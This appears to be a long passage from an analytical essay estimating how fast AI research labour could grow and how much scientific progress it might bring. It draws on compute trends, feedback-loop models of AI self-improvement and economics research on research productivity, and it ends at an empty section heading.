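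Computing power has grown somewhat faster than the 2025 paper assumed. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) found that the total capacity of AI chips from all major designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By January 2026 it exceeded the equivalent of 15 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). The growth may already be slowing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A total can't keep growing faster than the additions to it, so if that pace holds, growth in the total will fall towards 2.5-fold a year.

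The table combines these figures, assuming the share of computing power used for inference stays constant. The last column shows the logarithmic growth rate of AI labour divided by that of human research effort.

| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in inference compute per year | Growth in AI labour per year | AI growth relative to human growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2025 estimate | 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 25-fold | 82 times |
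| Original estimate, cheaper hardware removed | 7.4-fold | 2.5-fold | 18-fold | 74 times |
| Square-root rule | 3.2-fold | 2.5-fold | 8-fold | 53 times |
| 2025 price data, hardware and competition removed | 3.2-fold | 2.5-fold | 8-fold | 53 times |
| 2026 average price fall, hardware removed | 8.7-fold | 3.3-fold | 29-fold | 86 times |
| 2026 price fall at a two-year-old level, hardware removed | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 60 times |

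The original 25-fold estimate is therefore still within the range of the evidence, but mainly for new abilities. The evidence better supports an eight- to tenfold estimate for a fixed level of ability over several years.

Counting raw calculations may understate what new chips can do. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated how many requests from AI agents the world's chips could serve at once. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the number of 8-bit calculations the chips could perform grew only 2.6-fold.

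The Russian technology site iXBT described the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The method models an agent that has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request, so the size and speed of a chip's memory matter as much as its arithmetic speed. Nvidia's newer GB300 chip can serve eight times as many such requests as the older H200. But when Epoch AI checked the model against a real system, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the next generation of chips offers only about a 2.2-fold improvement.

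Replacing 3.3 with 4.6 in the table and changing nothing else would be a mistake. Better memory also lowers the price of running AI, so we would also have to divide the price fall by a larger hardware gain, and the product would hardly change.

### From tokens to digital workers

Growth rates do not measure how much AI labour already exists. In 2025 Epoch AI roughly estimated this amount for OpenAI by comparing the number of tokens its models could process in a day with the number that would correspond to a human worker's day.

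1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips and used about 44% of them to run models. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumed that they achieve 5% to 30% of their maximum speed. That gives about 10^25 calculations a day.
2. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, needs an estimated 100 to 600 billion calculations for each token. OpenAI could therefore generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
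3. Usage figures point to a similar number. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, with a quarter as much again for other companies' use of the model, this comes to 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI combined both methods and took 19 trillion as its central estimate.
4. People think at around 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token were worth as much as a human one, 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of 80 million people.
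5. GPT-5 is often less economical than that. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has timed people on software tasks that it also gives to AI. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day. This gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined the results of the last two steps to estimate 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's computing power, would give only about 100,000.

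The central figure of 7 million is close to the world's ten million human researchers, but OpenAI plainly did not supply nearly as much research as they did. The calculation converts tokens into human labour using rates that come almost entirely from tasks GPT-5 can complete. If a person needs an hour to debug a program and GPT-5 needs 500,000 tokens, then 500,000 tokens count as an hour of that person's work. No such rate exists for a task at which GPT-5 fails however many tokens it uses. The 7 million therefore measures the labour available for tasks AI can already do, and it would measure research labour only if those tasks made up a researcher's whole job.

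Tokens have also become a less reliable measure since 2025. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents' token use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, grew 14-fold in the six months to August 2026. But more than 85% of those tokens came from cached prompts, which are earlier text that the agent rereads at each step. An agent that rereads a long record before every small action uses many tokens but may get little done.

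### How many agents could new chips run?

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could work at the same time, rather than counting tokens. They use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits AI chip production, to calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could build from 2025 to 2027. They then multiply that by the number of agents each chip can run.

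Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the number of agents that could run at once at 33 to 171 million for the most capable current models. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so agents running nonstop would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would supply as many hours as 8 billion employees.

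These numbers are what the hardware could support if companies used all of it to run agents. Slow data centre construction could delay some of this capacity, and customers may not want that many agents. The comparison with employees also equates an hour of an agent's time with an hour of a person's, although the agent may work several times faster or spend the hour on a mistake. The 2025 estimate was at least an attempt to measure tokens against finished work.

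One also can't calculate a growth rate by comparing 7 million workers in 2025 with 140 to 700 million by the end of 2027, because the first figure covers one company and the second covers the chips shipped worldwide over three years. Still, both make it hard to argue that a shortage of computing power would prevent parity with human researchers in the next few years. Even the low end of the later range is fourteen times the number of human researchers, so one-fourteenth of those agents would match their working hours.

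### More computing power for each task

Developers have used some of their new computing power to let each copy think for longer, which the baseline leaves out. According to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, testing a new model's best performance has become more expensive because reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, do better the more one spends on running them. But the talk also says that the cost of any fixed level of performance drops quickly. Gundlach and colleagues likewise warn that much recent progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models.

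FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows both trends. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to do the same, according to Epoch AI. But each token from the newer model cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell only threefold over the eight months. That is equivalent to a little over fivefold a year, and Epoch AI puts the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

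The first AI able to do a researcher's job might therefore be too expensive to use in large numbers. For example, a piece of research might cost $1,000 when a person does it and $50,000 when AI first manages it. If the AI price fell five- to tenfold a year, it would take about 20 to 29 months to match the human cost. This delay would not necessarily slow the growth in AI labour afterwards.

Companies could also choose more capable models over more agents for as long as better models keep arriving. Li and Bye's figures imply that the same chips could run at least ten times as many agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with the most capable models. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that users tend to choose models near the frontier, which is one of their reasons for thinking the baseline is too low. But this kind of growth comes from more capable models, so it can't support the claim that having more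 agents would be enough.

Benchmark prices also leave out much of the cost of finishing real work. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that open-ended tasks involve failed attempts, software to guide the AI, and human approval of the result. If an answer costs $1 to generate and $10 for a person to check, a 13-fold fall in the price of generating it lowers the total by only 8%. The price of a completed task could therefore fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year as long as people have to check the results.

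The cost of AI does not necessarily fall more slowly when measured per benchmark task instead of per token. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post on a software company's blog, uses cost-per-task data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. The tasks have known answers, so a computer can mark them cheaply. Research results can rarely be checked against a known answer, so checking them could remain expensive even as producing them becomes much cheaper.

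### How much of this labour does research?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the share of the world's inference compute that goes to research, only figures for broader categories. OpenAI's 44% covers running models, as opposed to training and experiments, and most of it served ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so even complete data on their use would leave out most of the total.

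AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading AI developer will use about 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers by the end of 2027. In that scenario, 6% is enough for about a million copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed. But these copies would be superintelligent and would work on AI itself, so the figure is little help in estimating how much computing power the rest of science might get.

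MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research receives a roughly constant share of inference compute. The size of that share does not affect the growth rate, but a smaller share means AI reaches parity later. If research receives 1% of inference compute, parity requires a hundred times as many agents in total as it would if research received all of it. At eightfold growth per year, this delays parity by a little over two years.

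The share could also rise. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring, which suggests that AI companies are already moving computing power towards their own research and development. An increase from 1% to 50% would multiply AI research labour by fifty, equivalent to almost two years of eightfold annual growth. Since the share cannot exceed 100%, raising it could bring parity forward or speed up the first years after it, but could not sustain a decade of growth.

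## Can the supply keep growing if AI does not improve itself?

AI research labour has three sources of growth. Companies buy more chips, human researchers find ways to do the same work with fewer chips, and AI systems have begun to help those researchers. The eight- to tenfold yearly growth of recent years came mostly from chips and human researchers, and neither can keep up its recent pace forever. This is why forecasts of very fast progress often assume that AI will improve itself, but the argument from quantity can hold under weaker assumptions.

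If AI reaches parity and its efficiency then stops improving, but companies keep doubling the computing power that runs it every year, the next ten years would bring about 81 years' worth of progress at the usual values of λ and β. (Ten doublings of total effort would bring 97, but here only the AI half doubles.) If computing power stayed fixed and efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year, the decade would bring about 125 years' worth. Either source alone could therefore bring close to a century of progress in a decade, provided it lasted the full ten years.

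### The conservative scenario

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, inference compute doubles every year and efficiency rises 2.5-fold, so the supply of AI research labour grows fivefold a year. Over ten years, computing power grows about a thousandfold and efficiency about ten thousandfold.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a 2.5-fold yearly gain in training efficiency, which is slower than the current threefold gain. If running efficiency rises only with the square root of training efficiency, it grows 1.6-fold a year and AI labour grows 3.2-fold. The decade then contains about 175 years' worth of progress instead of 280.

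It is harder to see who would find a ten thousandfold improvement. AI companies have kept efficiency rising by hiring very quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. Hiring has to slow down long before a decade has passed, because a company of 5,000 people that doubled its staff every year would by then employ five million, half as many people as now do research worldwide.

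Suppose hiring stops at parity and AI does nothing to improve AI. The rough figures that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that efficiency has risen in proportion to research effort. On that basis, a fixed staff that begins by raising efficiency 2.5-fold a year would raise it only about tenfold over the decade, because each improvement makes the next harder to find. If chips kept doubling every year, the decade would still bring roughly 130 years' worth of progress.

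That case is artificial, since an AI that can do researchers' work in general could presumably do AI research too. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario excludes only a software feedback loop, which they define as improvement that continues without any increase in physical inputs. AI could still help to improve AI for as long as companies kept adding chips.

### When the loop sustains itself

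*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the software loop, in which better AI enlarges the AI research workforce, which then produces better AI. Many technologies help improve themselves in this way, but with little effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier. It saved time for researchers, including those at Xerox who were designing better copiers, but the effect died out almost at once.

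*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a small model to show when such a loop keeps going. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, it was published by the research organisation Forethought. In the model, one AI writes one research paper a month on a fixed set of chips. After two papers, each AI needs half as much computing power, so the same chips can run two AIs.

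If the second doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and each later doubling is quicker. Taken literally, the model then gives infinite progress after eight months.

The loop sustains itself on fixed computing power only if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Researchers measure this with r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so r must be above 1.

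The production function gives the same condition, where A is now the efficiency of AI software and r equals λ/β. When the number of chips is fixed, research effort is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate increases with A only if λ is greater than β, which means r is greater than 1. For the economy as a whole, r is about 0.31, so the loop can sustain itself only if AI software is far easier to keep improving than technology in general.

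A loop with r below 1 still helps while chips are multiplying. AI labour grows at the rate of computing power plus the rate of efficiency, and in the long run efficiency grows r times as fast as the labour that improves it. If AI does that work, the two facts together give:

growth rate of AI labour = growth rate of computing power / (1 − r)

These growth rates are logarithmic. If computing power doubles every year, AI labour grows 3.2-fold a year when r is 0.4 and tenfold when r is 0.7. The fivefold growth in the conservative scenario requires an r of about 0.57. AI would therefore have to take over AI research, but the feedback loop would not have to be self-sustaining.

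### Estimates of r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared gains in several kinds of software with the growth of research on them. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adjusted one of the results for a future in which AI does all AI research. Tadepalli made a separate estimate for the efficiency of AI on tasks it can already do. The table gives the values from Erdil and colleagues as Forethought reports them.

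| What improves | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
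| AI software, after full automation of AI research | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| AI output per unit of computing power | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Training efficiency of language models | about 1 | – | Cunningham and colleagues |

Most of the central estimates are at or above 1, but every range in the table extends both below and above 1. Tadepalli also requires AI to take on new tasks fast enough, and the loop sustains itself in 49% of his simulations.

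Davidson and Houlden reached 1.2 by adjusting the 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because better training also produces more capable AI, then raised it to about 4 to allow for improvements made after training. They reduced it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow. They cut it again, to 1.7, because researchers have found easy gains each time hardware reached a new scale, and could not find such gains on a fixed stock of chips. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 on the assumption that improvements get harder to find as software approaches its limits.

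An argument about quantity should leave out the doubling for capability, because it reflects smarter AI rather than more AI. By the square-root rule, doubling training efficiency lets the same chips run only about 1.4 times as many equally able copies. Removing the doubling for capability lowers r from 1.4 to 0.7, and the reductions for experiments and hardware, applied in proportion, would lower it further to about 0.3.

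Other evidence suggests a higher value. Forethought reports OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to run image-recognition systems of a given accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. Running efficiency therefore doubled every 15 months, about as fast as training efficiency, which doubled every 16. If that holds for future AI, the square-root correction is too large. A loop that adds only copies may well not sustain itself, but even an r of 0.3 would turn a yearly doubling of chips into 2.7-fold yearly growth in AI labour, more than the roughly 2.2-fold growth needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

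All these numbers rest on weak data. Erdil and colleagues point out that nobody knows which researchers to count. For a chess program, analysts could count the few people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow group grows much faster. Analysts who count only researchers may also credit them with progress that came from more computing power for experiments, and so overestimate r. In many cases, no measure of research effort explained the data significantly better than assuming that effort made no difference.

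In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call for experiments that directly test how AI progress responds to its inputs, because they conclude that more analysis of the same records will not settle the matter.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues look at the loop as it works today, including gains from more capable AI. They call progress self-sustaining if AI capabilities would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. That requires the product of three terms to be greater than 1:

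return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

They estimate the return to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so r equals 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Past models suggest that tripling efficiency raises the score by about seven points, which makes the third term 6.5.

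There is almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives 0.15, which means a one-point rise in the index would have to increase research effort by 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

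Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is about 9% a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff surveyed about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point. They conclude that AI progress is probably not self-sustaining at present.

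Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from the staff's own judgement. Research also depends on computing power, so total research effort grows by less than people's speed does. Both reasons suggest that the true figure is below 9%. However, the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, and they think the effect is growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. They therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

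The 15% threshold is uncertain too. In one estimate they cite, efficiency rises tenfold a year when every kind of software improvement is included. That would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. In another, efficiency rises only 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, which would put the threshold at 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which, for the same progress, would mean a lower return and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

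Cunningham and colleagues also give a formula that avoids staff surveys. It takes the percentage increase in AI copies that would be worth as much as one index point, and multiplies it by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Older data suggest that the increase is 15% to 30%, so AI companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI, and possibly all of them, to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think companies probably still spend little on running AI compared with staff and experiments. This makes me more confident that the loop was not yet self-sustaining when they wrote.

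An acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making an algorithm run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. It could be enough to support the argument from quantity, because it would make copies cheaper to run, provided the copies can already do research in other fields. But some of these gains are limited. Software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become only twice as fast, so progress might come in short spurts.

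### Chips, power and money

If AI contributes little to its own improvement, growth in the supply of AI research labour depends heavily on whether companies can keep adding chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow by another factor of about 10,000 before power and other constraints stopped them. At the current rate of 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years. Even with enough power, a shortage of chips or training data could stop this growth, as could delays in moving data between chips.

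Their conservative scenario begins at that point. It assumes that limits on electricity have stopped training runs from growing, but that computing power for running AI still grows another thousandfold. This is possible because chips in a training run must exchange data constantly, whereas a company can run separate copies of an AI wherever it finds electricity. Still, a thousandfold increase is a lot to expect from an industry that has just reached a power limit. Even if the energy chips need per calculation halved every two years, running a thousand times as much computation would take 32 times as much electricity.

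The cost would also become very large. Computing power per dollar has recently risen by about 49% a year, so doubling computing power each year means spending about 34% more each year, or 19 times as much after ten years. An industry that started by spending 0.5% of world output on chips would then be spending nearly 10% if world output did not grow. Local opposition can delay construction even when funding is available. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that opponents forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

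Faster economic growth could pay for some of this. In the *economic loop*, AI raises output or a company's revenue, the extra money buys more chips, and those chips run more AI. This loop could work even if AI never improved its own software. For example, if output grew by 20% a year, companies spent a constant share of it on chips, and hardware kept improving at its recent rate, computing power would grow about 1.8-fold a year.

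*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with a technological one, in which progress in one field of research helps the others. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither is strong enough alone. In a simple simulation that automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, so the result is best read as a sign of very strong acceleration within the model.

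There is little sign so far that AI pays for its own expansion through the wider economy. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, but investors still pay for most of what the companies spend. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The economic loop is also slower than the one in AI software, because companies must earn the money and build the data centres. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that loops other than the software one may take five to twenty years to transform society, rather than a few months.

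### What survives if the loop is weak

The table shows how much progress there would be in the first ten years after parity under different assumptions about chips and efficiency. It uses the standard values of λ and β, and assumes that AI can do all of a researcher's job and that human research effort keeps growing 4% a year.

| Computing power for running AI | Efficiency | Yearly growth in AI labour | Years' worth of progress in ten years |
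|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | Rises 2.5-fold a year | 5-fold | about 280 |
| Doubles every year | Weak loop, r = 0.4 | 3.2-fold | about 175 |
| Doubles every year | Fixed human staff, no help from AI | slows towards 2-fold | about 130 |
| Doubles every year | No further gains | 2-fold | about 80 |
| Constant spending, cheaper chips | Weak loop, r = 0.4 | 1.9-fold | about 75 |
| Constant spending, cheaper chips | No further gains | 1.5-fold | about 37 |
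| No growth | No further gains | none | about 15 |

A century of technological progress in a decade could therefore happen without a self-sustaining loop of AI improving itself, but only if computing power keeps growing quickly or efficiency keeps rising. If spending on chips levelled off and efficiency stopped improving, progress would still be almost four times as fast as before, because chips would keep getting cheaper.

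A weak feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips produces only a short burst of rapid software progress. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and AI software takes one month to double when AI first automates AI research. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so software improves roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year. If the pattern continued, the second year would bring only a fourfold improvement and the third about 2.4-fold.

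Growth in chips could sustain the acceleration for as long as that growth continued. If AI labour doubled every year for five years after parity and then stayed constant, technology growth would rise to nearly 10% a year, then fall to about 4.5% over the next five years. The decade would bring about 45 years' worth of progress.

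## How much effort is lost to duplication and to harder problems?

Nearly every projection so far has used exponents of 0.75 for the duplication parameter λ and 2.4 for the difficulty parameter β. Economists have measured how quickly research gets harder, at least for the economy as a whole, but the value of λ is mostly an assumption. λ also matters more over a single decade of AI-driven research. If effort grows fivefold a year, doubling β cuts the decade's progress from 279 years' worth to about 150, while halving λ instead cuts it to about 100.

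### How economists measure difficulty

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If ten researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% in a year, and it later takes twenty to achieve the same 2%, research productivity has halved. The paper counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so money spent on equipment counts as if it had been spent on hiring more researchers.

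Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density has doubled about twenty times since then, so each doubling has needed roughly 15% more researchers than the last. If we ignore duplication, that makes β only about 0.2.

For the economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by about 5% a year while the technology level has risen by roughly 1.6% a year. Each 1% rise in technology therefore went with a fall of about 3.1% in research productivity, which gives a β of 3.1 if λ is 1. If λ is 0.75, crowding explains part of the fall and β is 2.4. The ratio of λ to β is almost the same in both cases, at 0.32 and 0.31.

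β is 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy mostly because progress in chips is measured by transistor counts and progress in the economy by total factor productivity. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not make a country's workers twice as productive, so chips have to improve enormously to raise total factor productivity a little. AI researchers could therefore make very rapid progress in a field with a low β and still have only a modest effect on the economy's technology level.

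Some of the dispute about these results is about words. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year, from about 100 bushels to 150, so their growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would treat the falling growth rate as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, while others would point out that the same number of researchers kept adding the same amount. The argument from quantity doesn't depend on who is right, because constant gains from constant effort are the case in which β equals 1.

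Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, repeated the analysis with three decades of data on firms in China and Germany and found the same decline in research productivity as in the United States.

### Are ideas scarcer, or do they just add less to growth?

This method treats productivity growth as growth in ideas, so its estimate of β also reflects anything else that holds productivity back, such as regulation or weak competition.

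*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses Census Bureau records of American firms from 1977 to 2021 to study separately how many patents firms obtain for their research spending and how much a firm's productivity grows when it patents more.

Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose over the period, whether patents were counted equally, weighted by citations, or limited to breakthroughs. The unweighted number per dollar fell among publicly traded firms, which many earlier studies relied on. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% by the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity did not weaken. But the growth not explained by each firm's own patents fell, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they suggest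 that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. If the ideas that matter most for growth are never patented, they could be getting scarcer without affecting these figures. Spending and patents may also be correlated partly because firms spend more on research in years when they have promising things to work on.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) find that the return on an extra dollar of research capital roughly doubled in American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. They also doubt that research productivity within firms could have fallen by 8% to 10% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimated, without managers noticing and cutting research budgets.

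Their explanation is that firms now make one another's inventions obsolete more quickly. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program for personal computers, came out in 1979 and soon faced more than 18 rivals, all adding features without knowing which ones customers would want. In 1983 Lotus released the program that replaced VisiCalc. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead be harder to sell.

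The implications for AI depend on whether the other obstacles grow with time or with the number of inventors. If tighter regulation has slowed growth a little more each year, regardless of how many ideas people had, then β overstates the difficulty of research, and a sudden large increase in AI research would achieve more than the model predicts. Obsolescence, by contrast, gets worse as more inventors compete. A million AI researchers improving spreadsheets would mostly make each other's work obsolete, and a model that mistakenly attributed this loss to harder problems would still be about right in its predictions.

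### Harder problems or weaker researchers?

A decline in the average researcher's ability could also lower research productivity. The share of the American workforce employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most talented people were already doing research, the newcomers would tend to be weaker, and output per researcher would fall even if ideas were no harder to find.

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. They infer ability from earnings. People who leave research earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than the average researcher. In their model, the main cause of the decline is the expansion of college education. They also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of new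 PhD students dropped substantially after the government added places in 2002.

After correcting for this decline, Ekerdt and Wu predict long-run growth 1.85 times as fast as standard models do. The ten-millionth copy of an AI model is as able as the first, so AI researchers would avoid the part of the historical slowdown that came from this decline.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes this result to mean that falling ability explains about half of the apparent duplication, so that λ for AI would be closer to 1. But Ekerdt and Wu's model assumes no duplication (λ = 1), and correcting for falling ability lowers β instead. With effort growing fivefold a year, raising λ to 1 and adjusting β to fit history increases the decade's progress from 279 years' worth to 310, whereas dividing β by 1.85 and leaving λ at 0.75 increases it to about 480. The second figure is only a rough guide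 because it mixes parameters from two models. Earnings are also a debatable measure of scientific talent, since researchers' pay depends partly on what employers outside research will offer.

As knowledge accumulates, new human researchers have more to learn before they can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones found that as a field's stock of knowledge grows, inventors are older when they make their first invention and work in larger teams. Some of the difficulty built into β may therefore come from the need to educate each new researcher. Copies of an AI model might avoid this problem, because a company has to train the model only once for all of them.

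### Why nobody has a good estimate of λ

Research effort and technology have both grown fairly smoothly for decades, so the historical record is enough to estimate the ratio of λ to β, but not λ itself. The best support MacAskill and Moorhouse cite for their value of λ is work by Charles Jones and John Williams, which provides some evidence that λ is greater than 0.5.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) fits the growth of AI papers, patents and benchmark scores with a formula in which output depends on the number of researchers to the power 0.8. Doubling the researchers while keeping the same computers would then raise output by 74%, compared with the 68% that a λ of 0.75 implies. The 0.8 is not an independent estimate of λ, because the paper takes it from the share of research organisations' output that goes to payroll. The paper also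 assumes that doubling both researchers and computers exactly doubles output, which rules out any loss to duplication.

The patent response in Fort and colleagues' data, which reached 0.48 by the 2010s, is also an incomplete estimate because it describes only what a single firm gets from its own spending. It leaves out what other firms learn from the invention and the projects they abandon because someone else got there first.

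A sudden change in research effort would be much more informative, because the technology level barely moves in the first year or two. Problems have little time to get harder, so almost all of the change in pace comes from λ. If the number of researchers doubled overnight, progress would speed up by 68% with a λ of 0.75, by 41% with 0.5 and by 19% with 0.25.

### What happened when research effort jumped

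Two of the cleaner cases involve refugees and émigrés, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite both as suggestive evidence that more researchers produce more research. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) examines the chemists who fled Nazi Germany. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields compared with the fields of other German chemists, mainly because the émigrés attracted new researchers rather than because existing inventors produced more. This shows that a field can absorb newcomers productively. It doesn't give a value for λ, because the émigrés were unusually able and their fields gained other researchers as well.

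*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) gives much less support to the argument. Many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after 1992. American mathematicians who worked on the same topics became less productive, and some moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much.

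Taken at face value, that would put λ close to zero. A more likely explanation is that the number of university posts did not grow with the number of mathematicians, so newcomers took posts that others would have had. AI researchers don't need professorships, but the episode suggests that adding talented people to a field may do little if something else they need stays fixed, even in mathematics, where the constraint is not laboratories.

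Large increases in funding are harder to interpret. The US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. But research effort did not necessarily double, because some of the money went on buildings, equipment and higher pay, and new scientists take years to train. Comparing the extra discoveries with the extra dollars would therefore measure those delays and price rises as well as duplication.

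The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that some duplication is worth paying for. Its managers did not know which method of producing bomb material would work, so they built plants to enrich uranium in three ways and reactors to make plutonium. Trying one method at a time would have been cheaper and probably much slower. AI labour could make this strategy affordable in ordinary research, at least where trying an approach takes thought and computation rather than a new factory. But the project had an unusually definite goal and almost unlimited funds, so its speed is weak evidence of how a tenfold increase in effort would affect science in general.

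### Do copies of one model repeat each other?

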